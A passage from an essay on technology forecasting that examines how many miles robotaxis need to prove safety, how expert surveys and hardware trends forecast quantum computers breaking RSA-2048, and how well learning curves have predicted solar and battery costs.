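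The work doesn't get easier over time, because the remaining faults are rarer and more varied. A car might have one fault that appears every 1,000 miles and a thousand others that each appear once in a million miles. The common fault causes as many failures as all the rare ones combined. Engineers can remove the common fault with one repair, but to halve the failures from the rare ones they have to find and fix 500 different faults, each of which takes about a million miles of driving to appear once.

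A large fleet also encounters rare events often. Waymo equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, and in June 2026 its cars were covering over 4 million miles a week. Something that happens to a typical driver once in a lifetime therefore happens to the fleet four or five times a week. Brooks saw one such case outside his house in November 2025. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a truck whose load stuck out behind it, and each time he walked towards the car to make it back up. He thinks any human driver would have seen the problem and turned round.

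### How many miles it takes to prove safety

People care most about deaths, but deaths are also the rarest outcome, so measuring them takes the most driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the US rate as 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, and between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014.

Suppose a self-driving car has exactly the 2022 human rate, r. The chance that it drives m miles with no deaths is e^(−rm). To reject that rate with 95% confidence, the car needs a run of miles without a death that would happen only 5% of the time at the human rate:

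m = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / (1.34 per 100 million) ≈ 224 million miles

One death along the way raises the requirement to about 354 million miles, and two raise it to 470 million. At the lowest recent human rate, 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would still have to drive 272 million miles without a death. In October 2018 Waymo's test cars had driven about 10 million miles on public roads, nearly all of them with a person ready to take over, so nobody could have known at the height of the optimism whether these cars were as safe as human drivers.

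The number of miles needed also depends on how much safer the car is than human drivers. A car with a fifth of the human death rate has an 87% chance of passing within 470 million miles. A car that is only 20% safer would need around 11 billion miles for an 80% chance, which is half a century of driving at Waymo's pace in June 2026.

Companies can get an answer sooner by counting less severe crashes. With a human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, 14 million miles without one would be enough. Using injuries to judge the risk of death assumes that the car reduces both in roughly the same proportion, which is plausible but not certain. Every software update also weakens the evidence a little, because the earlier miles were driven with a slightly different version.

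### How the cars compare with human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. Waymo employees wrote the paper, but other evidence supports it.

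The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, published its own study in July 2026. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). For crashes of all kinds, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, perhaps because the cities differ in which crashes are reported to the police.

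Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new while many human drivers have old ones. An insurance study over 25.3 million miles therefore also compared Waymo with recent models that have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the study's finding that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

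The injury figure has also stayed about the same while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold. It was 80% over the first 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and Waymo now reports 82% over 270 million miles to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. That mileage exceeds the 224 million that would be needed to make the case on deaths if there had been none. However, people have died in crashes that involved a Waymo, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a row of stopped cars. The national death rate also includes fast rural roads where Waymo doesn't operate. The evidence that Waymo reduces injuries is therefore very strong, but it is still unclear whether it reduces deaths alone.

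### The car that was supposed to drive anywhere

In 2016, most people pictured a "self-driving car" as one they could own and that would take them wherever they told it to, on any road and in most weather. Brooks points out that the phrase has since come to mean a taxi service. Engineers call a car level 4 if it drives itself within a limited area and under set conditions, and level 5 if it can drive itself anywhere a person could drive. In January 2026, Brooks knew of no company that claimed to have reached level 5.

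Waymo's 14 service areas add up to about 1,600 square miles, less than a thousandth of the country's land. All but a few have mild winters. Denver, where it snows heavily, has had public riders only since September 2026, and it was not among the three cities where Waymo stopped requiring invitations in October.

Tesla came closest to promising self-driving cars that people could own. Many buyers paid extra for its self-driving software partly because Musk said their cars would earn money as taxis when the owners weren't using them. In 2024, he announced that the taxi service would use a purpose-built vehicle. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer had predicted in 2016 that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025.

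At least one forecaster distinguished self-driving taxis from privately owned self-driving cars from the start. In 2018 Ted Sanders, who later co-wrote the essay that puts the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, gave a 90% chance that nobody would be able to buy a self-driving car by 2025. He also gave a 90% chance that self-driving taxis would arrive years before private sales, and he expected the taxis to spread slowly, city by city. These forecasts look correct so far. Private cars still have no predicted arrival date to check, and Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in June 2025 that he tends to avoid specific predictions about level 5.

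## Repeated surveys and hardware extrapolation for quantum computing

No quantum computer has factored an RSA-2048 number, and nobody knows whether one ever will, so there is no arrival date to score forecasts against, as there was for robotaxis. But two groups have made unusually detailed forecasts of it. One has asked a panel of experts the same question every year since 2019, and the other fitted trend lines to hardware records in 2020. We can check whether the experts' odds for a given year have changed, and compare the trend lines with the hardware built since.

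### The yearly survey

Michele Mosca and Marco Piani, of the security company evolutionQ, run the survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies risks to finance. Their first report came out in November 2019, and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2020* (Mosca and Piani, 2020) already described a shift in opinion. The panel had 40 members in the 2022 report, 37 in 2023, 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025.

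The main question has always been how likely it is that, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years from now, someone will have built a machine that can factor a 2048-bit number in under a day. Experts choose one of seven answers, from "extremely unlikely" (below 1%) to "extremely likely" (above 99%). The answers cover very unequal ranges. The middle one, "neither likely nor unlikely", runs from 30% to 70%.

Mosca and Piani average the answers twice, first using the lowest probability each answer allows and then the highest. In 2024, for example, 15 of the 32 experts put the ten-year chance below 5%, seven put it between 5% and 30%, five chose the middle answer and five went above 70%. The average was 19% using the lowest probabilities and 34% using the highest. The experts disagree a lot, but the gap between the two averages reflects only the width of the answer ranges.

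### The same answers with a fixed end date

The ten-year figure has risen in every survey since 2022, and the 2025 figure is the highest in the series. But the ten-year horizon ends later in each survey, so to compare them we can estimate the chance of arrival by 2035 from each one. In 2022 the ten-year answers (for 2032) averaged 10–27%, and the fifteen-year answers (for 2037) averaged 31–55%. A straight line between them gives 23–44% for 2035.

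| Survey | Chance within ten years | Ten years ends in | Estimated chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10–27% | 2032 | 23–44% |
| 2023 | 17–31% | 2033 | 23–40% |
| 2024 | 19–34% | 2034 | 23–40% |
| 2025 | 28–49% | 2035 | 28–49% |

From 2022 to 2024, the experts' odds for 2035 did not rise, so the whole increase in the ten-year figure came from its later end date. In 2025 the odds did rise, but by less than the ten-year figure suggests. The high reading went up 9 points for a fixed date, compared with 15 points for the rolling ten-year date.

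The earliest panels were even more optimistic. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) reports that half of the 2019 experts thought it "likely or highly likely" that quantum computers could break RSA-2048 by 2035. The survey defines "likely" as more than 70%, so the panel's average was at least 35%, even if everyone in the other half answered zero. In 2025, only six of the 26 experts chose "likely" or better, and the low reading of the average was 28%. That is a record for the ten-year forecast, but it is still below what the 2019 panel implied for roughly the same date.

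Sevilla and Riedel probably used "likely" strictly, to exclude the middle answer of about 50%. If they included it, the two panels would match, because 13 of the 26 experts in 2025 chose the middle answer or higher, and the odds would be unchanged after six years of work. But according to Ivezic (2026), whose review has the same title as their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani themselves note that the surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher estimates for the mid-2030s. They blame the later dip on the aftermath of the pandemic, when venture capital tightened and some research programmes paused.

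For dates close to 2030, the experts have clearly lowered their odds. According to Sevilla and Riedel, 22.7% of the 2019 panel thought a break by 2030 was at least likely. In 2024, one of 32 experts said the same of 2029, or three if we count those who chose the middle answer. We should expect such a fall when a date gets close and the machine is still far off.

Some of the drift is deliberate. In the 2023 survey, one respondent reported giving about the same odds every year since 2019, which pushes the timeline back a year each time, and added, "This is intentional." Someone who believes in a constant hazard rate should answer this way. In 2022, another respondent refused to go above 50% for any horizon, because in 20 years either the machine would exist or researchers would have found out what was blocking it. An almost identical comment in the 2024 report, presumably from the same person,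 gives the period as "20–25 years", which moves the date by which the question would be settled from 2042 to between 2044 and 2049.

### How much 26 experts can tell us

Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum security consulting firm, thinks the panel is too small and the answers too coarse for year-to-year changes to mean much. Mosca and Piani also warn that someone who thinks the chance is around 30% could reasonably choose either of two answers, and might switch between them from one year to the next. On the high reading, that switch changes the person's score from 30% to 70%.

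The spread of the answers suggests that chance alone would typically have moved the high average by roughly nine or ten points if the 2024 and 2025 panels had been independent random samples of experts. The actual rise for a fixed date was 9 points, no more than chance would typically produce. Many of the same people answered in both years, which should make the comparison more reliable, but dropouts can shift the average a lot in a panel this small. If the six most pessimistic experts of 2024 had not replied in 2025, the high average would have risen from 34% to 42% without anyone changing their mind.

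(Ivezic gives the low reading for 2024 as 14%, which makes the jump look larger. Mosca and Piani's summary of the 2024 report gives 19%; the 14% is their high reading for five years.)

Following the same people over time would help. Twenty experts had answered every survey through 2022, 18 through 2023 and 14 through 2024. Mosca and Piani find that these repeat respondents' odds for a given calendar year are more consistent than the full panel's, and they suspect that part of the pessimism in 2023 came from changes in the panel's membership.

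The panel also does not represent everyone who might know. No respondent in 2025 was based in China, and Ivezic counts few from the companies building the machines. Most of the panel works on quantum computing, and evolutionQ sells protection against quantum attacks, as the reports disclose. Ivezic sells advice on the same threat and promotes a rival way of tracking it. I would not read much into a change of a few points in a single year, though none of this shows that the averages are wrong.

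### Extrapolating from hardware records

Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel tried to do without opinion. They collected published figures for quantum computers from 2003 to 2020 and looked at two numbers, the count of physical qubits and the error rate of operations on pairs of qubits. Neither is enough alone, since a million qubits with errors above the critical value can't support a single reliable one. They therefore combined the two into an index, the generalized logical qubit:

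N_L = N_P / [4 × log(√10 × p / p_L) / log(p_thr / p) + 1]²

Here N_P is the number of physical qubits, p their error rate, p_thr the critical value of about 1%, and p_L the target error rate for the logical qubit, which Sevilla and Riedel set at one in 10¹⁸. The square of the bracketed term is the number of physical qubits each logical qubit requires. The index can be a fraction, so it can describe machines too small to hold even one logical qubit.

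They took 4,100 logical qubits as the requirement for breaking RSA-2048. The formula then gives these totals:

| Physical error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits to break RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47,000 | 190 million |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 16 million |
| 0.01% | 900 | 3.7 million |

Cutting error rates from 0.5% to 0.1% helps as much as building twelve times as many qubits, so the forecast depends heavily on how fast error rates fall.

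Only 12 machines in the dataset had errors low enough for the index to be defined, too few for a direct fit. Sevilla and Riedel therefore used 39 papers from 2007 to 2020 on superconducting machines, the type Google and IBM build. They kept only the results that set a new record for qubits or for errors, fitted one exponential trend to the qubit records and another to the error records, and combined the two. To see how much the answer depended on particular papers, they repeated this 1,000 times on random resamples of the data.

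The median trend reached one generalized logical qubit in early 2030 and 4,100 in early 2050. Fault tolerance means computing reliably with unreliable parts. Sevilla and Riedel put the chance of a proof of concept before 2026 below 5%, and the chance of a machine able to factor RSA-2048 before 2039 also below 5%. They considered the model optimistic because it used only record results, ignored the trade-off between the number and quality of qubits, and assumed exponential progress would continue. They doubted this assumption, especially for error rates, and said their own beliefs did not exactly match the model's forecasts.

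The forecast dates depended heavily on the choice of data. Using only machines from 2014 onwards, when superconducting devices first had more than two qubits, gave much earlier dates. Fitting all papers instead of just the records gave far later ones. Sevilla and Riedel also tested the method by fitting the early years and predicting the later ones, and 9 out of 10 results fell within the 90% range. But those predictions covered only a few years, so they are a weak test of a thirty-year forecast.

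The 2025 panel's answers imply a chance of about 46–66% by 2039, at least nine times this model's figure.

More recently, Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator*, extended the published roadmaps of three manufacturers to estimate when a quantum computer could break RSA-2048. They got 2034 for IBM, 2033 for IonQ and 2028 for QuEra, but they regard the roadmaps as overly optimistic, QuEra's in particular. They also had to guess how many physical qubits each logical qubit needs. Their starting values range from 32 for IonQ to 264 for IBM, and they assume that these fall by 23% a year, whereas Sevilla and Riedel's formula gives about 4,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. Any errors in the roadmaps carry over into the estimated dates, and carmakers and fusion companies have a poor record of meeting their own plans.

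### Did fault tolerance arrive before 2026?

The deadline for Sevilla and Riedel's first forecast has passed, but whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as proof-of-concept fault tolerance. In 2024 Google's team showed on its Willow processor that errors fell as the code grew. Its largest logical qubit also lasted more than twice as long as the best physical qubit on the chip, which researchers call going beyond break-even. If these results count, the event happened more than a year before the deadline, though Sevilla and Riedel had given it less than a 5% chance. A forecast of 5% would then get a squared-error score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

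But the test they had written down was stricter and required the index to exceed 1. Willow's 101-qubit code fell far short. Even with physical errors at 0.1%, 101 qubits amount to about 0.025 of a generalized logical qubit. The Willow qubit failed about once in 700 cycles, while the index requires one failure in 10¹⁸. By this test the forecast was right, and its 5% probability scores 0.0025.

Experts on the survey panel had also disagreed beforehand about what would be convincing. In 2022 Alexandre Blais, of the Université de Sherbrooke, asked for a logical qubit that reached break-even with errors below a useful threshold. Tracy Northup, of the University of Innsbruck, wanted repeated error correction together with logical operations on 10 to 100 logical qubits. Willow arguably met Blais's standard but fell far short of Northup's, because it stored a logical qubit and did not compute with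 it. Ivezic notes that other kinds of hardware have since gone beyond break-even as well. Those results don't affect the score, because the forecast covered only superconducting machines.

I would score this forecast in Sevilla and Riedel's favor, because they fixed the rule in advance. But one failure in 10¹⁸ is a strange standard for a proof of concept. With a target of one in 10¹⁰, which is enough for many applications, the formula gives about 960 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 4,000. A reader who took the abstract to mean that error correction would not work before 2026 would have been wrong.

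The experts seem to have reacted to the same result. Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, of Saarland University, said in the 2023 survey that the field was slightly behind schedule because nobody had broken even yet. By the 2025 survey Google had broken even, and respondents named its Willow chip as one of the main reasons for their higher odds.

### The target moved too

Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated hardware progress but kept the requirement fixed at 4,100 logical qubits, and it has since fallen sharply. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher reduced it to 1,730 logical qubits, according to Ivezic, and Gidney built on their method for his 2025 estimate of under a million physical qubits. In early 2026, a design called the Pinnacle Architecture lowered the estimate to below 100,000 physical qubits.

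| Estimate | Physical qubits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and a co-author, 2019 | 20 million | Errors of 0.1%, links only between neighbouring qubits, a run of eight hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | The same hardware, a run of several days |
| Pinnacle Architecture, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Codes that link distant qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | "Cat" qubits that go about a hundred years without one type of error |

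Each of the later designs needs fewer qubits partly because it has some other requirement. Gidney's 2025 machine would take days, compared with hours for the 2019 design, so it would miss the 24-hour limit in the Global Risk Institute's survey. The Pinnacle design uses low-density parity-check codes, which pack more logical qubits into the same hardware but need connections between qubits that may be far apart, and these are awkward to make on a superconducting chip. Dave Bacon, of Google, said in the 2023 survey that such codes still posed too many challenges for hardware, although Stephanie Simmons, of the company Photonic, thought everyone should be designing for them. Cat qubits store information in a way that almost rules out one of the two types of error, so the code mainly has to correct the other.

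The fall in the number of physical qubits needed still brings the forecast forward. Sevilla and Riedel's median trend goes from 1 to 4,100 logical qubits in 20 years, doubling about every 20 months. If the machine needs a twentieth of the physical qubits, the median date moves from 2050 to about 2043. If it needs a two-hundredth, the date moves to about 2037, close to the expert panel's view. These estimates are crude, since the trend isn't a pure exponential and the newest designs need different hardware. But they suggest that much of the disagreement between the model and the panel comes from how many qubits the machine needs, and less from the speed of progress.

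RSA-2048 may not be the first common encryption to be broken. In *Q Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, Shaw calls the focus on it "materially misguided" because recent work makes 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption vulnerable much earlier. Ivezic estimates that breaking elliptic-curve encryption would take roughly half as many physical qubits as breaking RSA-2048. Mosca and Piani have reasonably kept to RSA-2048 so that their surveys stay comparable, but a good forecast of when RSA-2048 will be broken could still be too late as a warning.

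### The jump of 2025 and 2026

Opinion moved quickly after the Willow result and Gidney's estimate. In November 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, long known for deflating claims about quantum computing, wrote on his blog that a fault-tolerant machine running Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring, was a live possibility before the next US presidential election, in 2028. This claim is much weaker than it may sound, because factoring 15 with error-corrected qubits would satisfy it and "live possibility" doesn't specify a probability. In 2026 Google set a 2029 deadline for completing its own move to encryption that quantum computers can't break, and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda announced that he had changed his mind about how urgently everyone else needs to do the same.

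These changes count as a jump, but mostly in judgements about what to do. Google's 2029 date is for a migration and is not a forecast that the machine will exist by then. Migration dates and forecasts can move separately because, under a rule Mosca proposed, an organisation is already exposed if the time its data must stay secret plus the time it needs to switch is longer than the time until the machine arrives. The secrecy period counts because an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. For example, a bank that needs five years to switch and must keep its records secret for ten is already too late if the machine arrives in 14 years, even if most experts expect it in 20.

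For such a bank, the chance of an early arrival matters more than the median date. If that chance rises from 1% to 5%, the sensible deadline can move by years while the median hardly moves. Mosca and Piani therefore designed their answer options to separate the lowest probabilities more finely than the middle ones.

Ivezic still calls the survey a valuable input, but thinks it goes out of date too quickly to be the only one. The 2025 panel answered before the Pinnacle paper and Google's new estimates for elliptic curves came out, so its answers didn't reflect the latest evidence when the report appeared in March 2026. Ivezic would also measure three things directly: how many logical qubits a machine has, how many operations it can perform before it fails, and how fast it performs them. These measurements would be more informative than an annual survey of 26 people, but they only show how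 far there is to go, and turning that distance into a date still requires somebody's opinion about the pace of progress.

The panel's comments show why a jump was always possible. In 2024, one respondent put the odds of breaking RSA within ten years near zero because the gap was enormous, but in the same comment expected that progress might at some point speed up "very suddenly". Progress may also have been hidden. In 2025, most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret work thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

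### Which number to extrapolate

Rodney Brooks uses a much simpler measure, the largest number a quantum computer has factored. From that record, he estimated that the machine was about 500 years away.

Researchers factored 15 with Shor's algorithm in 2001 and 21 in 2012, though both experiments used shortcuts that depended partly on knowing the answer. Measured in bits, the size of the number factored rose from 3.9 to 4.4. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach 2,048 bits about 580 years after 2012. Counting whole binary digits, 4 and 5, gives about 300 years instead. If the size grows by a constant amount each year, the wait is more than 20,000 years. Brooks's 500 years is therefore a fair reading of the record, but we can't learn much from a record that is consistent with anything from 300 years to more than 20,000.

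Aaronson has argued that this record should stay near zero until shortly before machines can factor large numbers. He compared demanding a slightly larger factored number to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. Without error correction, a machine fails long before it can finish factoring a number large enough to be interesting. With error correction, the remaining steps are comparatively easy. By Sevilla and Riedel's formula, at a physical error rate of 0.1%, making a logical qubit 100,000 times more reliable (from one failure in 10¹³ to one in 10¹⁸) takes only about twice as many physical qubits. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 140,000 times as many steps as factoring a 10-bit number, so a machine that could reliably do the small calculation would need a larger code and more logical qubits to do the large one, but no new principle.

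The factoring record would give more warning if quantum computers grew slowly. On the company roadmaps that Mejia and colleagues extended, a quantum computer breaks RSA-2048 only two to four years after one first beats an equally expensive ordinary computer at factoring any number. On Sevilla and Riedel's slower trend, factoring a 10-bit number would take about 20 logical qubits, which the median machine would have in about 2037. The record would then take more than a decade to reach 2,048 bits, giving people plenty of time to notice.

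Aaronson is right that the lack of progress since 2012 is very weak evidence against arrival in the 2030s. But the same reasoning makes his position hard to test by the measure outsiders understand most easily, and it could excuse a field that was making no progress. His position is still credible because other measures have improved. Logical error rates now fall as codes grow, which would not happen if the field were stuck. At the National Ignition Facility, too, fusion yield was a poor guide to how close ignition was, and the quality of the implosions was a better one.

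### The case that it will never work

The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for about two decades that large quantum computers will fail for fundamental reasons. He thinks noise in real devices can't be reduced enough for error correction to work at scale, and that errors will tend to affect many qubits at once. Error-correcting codes work best when errors are mostly independent.

Willow is strong evidence against the simplest version of this view, since its errors fell as the code grew to 101 qubits, but it doesn't show what would happen with hundreds of thousands. The unexplained hourly bursts of errors on Google's processor are the kind of event Kalai warns about. A five-day calculation on such hardware would encounter about 120 of them. Engineers may well find and remove the cause, but until they do, projections to much larger codes depend on the assumption that they will.

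Most of the survey panel is unconvinced by objections of this kind. When asked in 2024 what might delay the machine beyond 30 years, the experts worried most about ordinary engineering. Their second concern, far behind the first, was that known physics might have unexpected effects, such as unavoidable correlated noise. One respondent wrote that sceptics should now make a much stronger case or drop it. The panel leans optimistic, though, because people who think such a machine is impossible seldom work on building one. Even so, half of the 32 experts put the chance of success within 30 years below 95%, four below 70%, and one below 5%.

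In April 2023, on a cryptography mailing list, the cryptographer John Mattsson offered to bet $2,050 that no quantum computer would break RSA-2048 before 2050. Daniel J. Bernstein, also a cryptographer, accepted. Bernstein expects someone to publish the factors and plausibly attribute them to quantum computing. The deadline is almost exactly Sevilla and Riedel's median date, so under their 2020 model the bet was close to even.

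## Statistical tests on technologies with smooth learning curves

Forecasters trying to predict when a quantum computer will first break RSA-2048 will get at most one result to learn from. Solar panels, batteries and chips, however, have decades of yearly prices, so researchers can go back to any year in the record, forecast the later prices from the earlier ones and measure the errors. They have run thousands of these tests, called hindcasts, on products from transistors to beer.

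### Two laws of falling cost

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(t) is the inflation-adjusted cost in year t, and μ is its yearly rate of change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year.

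Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. It replaces time with x, the number of units that the industry has ever made:

p(x) = p(1) × x^(−w)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For batteries, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* finds a 28% fall per doubling, so 2^(−w) is 0.72 and w is about 0.47. If a battery pack costs $100 per kilowatt-hour today, it will cost $72 once the total number of batteries ever made has doubled. After a second doubling, which takes twice as much production as the first, it will cost $52.

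The two laws give the same forecast when production grows exponentially. Battery production has grown by about 60% a year. At that rate the cumulative total doubles every 18 months, so a 28% fall in price per doubling is a 20% fall per year. If growth slows, Moore's law still predicts the same yearly fall, but Wright's law predicts a smaller one. The battery paper projects a price of $27 in 2050, four doublings away from $100. At 60% growth a year, four doublings would take six years, so the projection presumably assumes that growth slows a great deal.

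Wright's law and Cotton-Barratt's model both measure effort in doublings. Under Wright's law, each doubling lowers the price for buyers, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's model it brings only a chance of success.

### Hindcasts on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each. They fitted six formulas to the data up to a given year, forecast the costs after it, and repeated this for every possible starting year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. A formula that combined both laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

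Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium and aluminium were among the most predictable technologies. Errors also grew quickly with the forecast horizon. From data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 25 times the bottom for 2030.

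Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran similar tests on 51 products and explained why the two laws forecast almost equally well. Wright's law can do much better than Moore's only if production grows erratically, and for most products it grows smoothly. Their hindcasts with Wright's law also used actual production figures for the later years, which a real forecaster would have to guess. They add that causation may run both ways, since a lower price brings more sales.

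### How wrong a curve is likely to be

A forecast is much more useful if it comes with a reliable estimate of its own error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the log cost moves by the steady drift μ plus a random shock n(t), whose typical size is K. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the forecast for every later year. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it from the current price. The expected squared error τ years ahead is then roughly

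K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, and the second comes from misjudging the drift. If the estimated drift is wrong by one percentage point a year, the forecast is wrong by about ten points after ten years, so this part of the error grows in proportion to the horizon. More data reduces this error. For a horizon of 17 years, the first term is 17 regardless of how much data there is. Having five years of data instead of 33 raises the second term from 8.8 to 57.8, which makes the typical error about 70% larger.

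Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Shocks seem to come in runs, with one good year tending to follow another. To allow for this, they added a persistence parameter and set it to 0.63 to match the observed errors, so the average size of the errors is no longer an independent check. The fit is still impressive because this one value gave a good match at nearly all of the 20 horizons.

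Over horizons longer than about 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than the formula predicted. Simple extrapolation across many technologies therefore tends to predict cost declines slightly too early.

The drift and noise vary enormously, and technologies that improve faster are usually noisier:

| Technology | Years of data | Yearly drift (μ) | Yearly noise (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
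| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | −0.45 | 0.38 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | 0.22 |

### A solar forecast from 2013

In 2013 a solar panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. With a drift of −0.10, the central forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15. The simple error formula gives the log price a variance of 0.15² × 25.8, or 0.58, and so a standard deviation of 0.76. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises the standard deviation to 1.03. The 2030 price would exceed the 2013 price only if the log price were more than 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, above the forecast. The chance of that is about 5%, the figure Farmer and Lafond give.

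The same method gives these forecasts, in 2013 dollars per watt:

| Year | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| 2020 | 0.41 | 0.13 to 1.27 |
| 2026 | 0.22 | 0.04 to 1.21 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.13 |

*Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reports that panels cost $0.11 per watt in China and $0.30 in the United States in September 2026, or about $0.08 and $0.21 in 2013 dollars. The American price is almost exactly on the central forecast, and the Chinese price is far below it but well within the forecast range. Since most panels come from China, the central forecast was probably too high for the world as a whole. The top of the range is also about 30 times the bottom, so falling within it is not a very demanding test.

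Politics also causes much of the "noise" in recent prices. The median price of panels imported to the United States rose by more than 40% after new tariffs (Casey, 2026, *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%*). China has removed a tax rebate on exported panels, which The Star's *Solar policy shift set to shake up industry* (2026) predicts will end a long price war and drive out manufacturers that depended on subsidies. In the third quarter of 2026, the cost of making panels in China was rising, yet standard export prices ended September below their early-July level (SMM, 2026, *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist*). Some of the recent fall in price may therefore reflect thin margins and subsidies, and could reverse even if manufacturing keeps improving.

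### Experts compared with formulas

Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic comparison of formulas with expert elicitations, in which specialists state a range for a future cost. They checked cost forecasts for six energy technologies, made up to ten years earlier, against actual costs in 2019. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the 5th-to-95th percentile ranges from four formulas were much more likely to contain the true cost than the experts' ranges. The formulas' central forecasts were also closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies.

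Both methods were too pessimistic. Their central forecasts of the 2019 cost were too high for five of the six technologies. The experts were also overconfident, since actual costs so often fell outside their ranges. But six energy technologies over a single decade are not six independent tests. A wave of government support could have pushed the costs of several of them below forecast together, and Meng's co-author Laura Diaz Anadon warns against generalising for much the same reason.

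Other comparisons also found that experts had overestimated costs. Wind experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half of what a 2015 survey had predicted, according to *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*. In 1,100 expert forecasts on electric trucks, battery packs were expected to cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that the market reached that price in 2024, though packs for trucks may cost more than the average pack.

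The largest collection of misses comes from the models that inform international climate policy. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 on the average projection and at least $54 on the most optimistic one, but it cost about $20. The modellers reported these projections in 2014, four years into the period.

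One cause was that many models used Wright's law but also included a floor, set by hand, below which the cost could never fall. Real costs repeatedly fell below these floors. When Way and colleagues ran Wright's law without floors on past data, most later costs of solar, wind and batteries were within its 95% forecast ranges. The method did worse on electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen and have a short, erratic record. Projections have improved since, but *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many are still too pessimistic about solar panels and batteries.

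Reputation may be another cause. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Heads of fusion and self-driving companies, by contrast, are under pressure to forecast rapid progress.

Experts may do better if they are instead asked how complex a design is and how much each project needs customising, as Sievert and colleagues (2024) do in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. The researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for similar designs. When they checked the method on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100%. The specialists presumably already knew how those technologies had turned out, so the method still needs a test on a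 new technology.

### The International Energy Agency's solar record

The International Energy Agency's outlooks underestimated both how much solar power the world would build and how cheap it would become. They usually projected flat annual demand for panels. The main scenario in the 2018 outlook instead projected a steady decline until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

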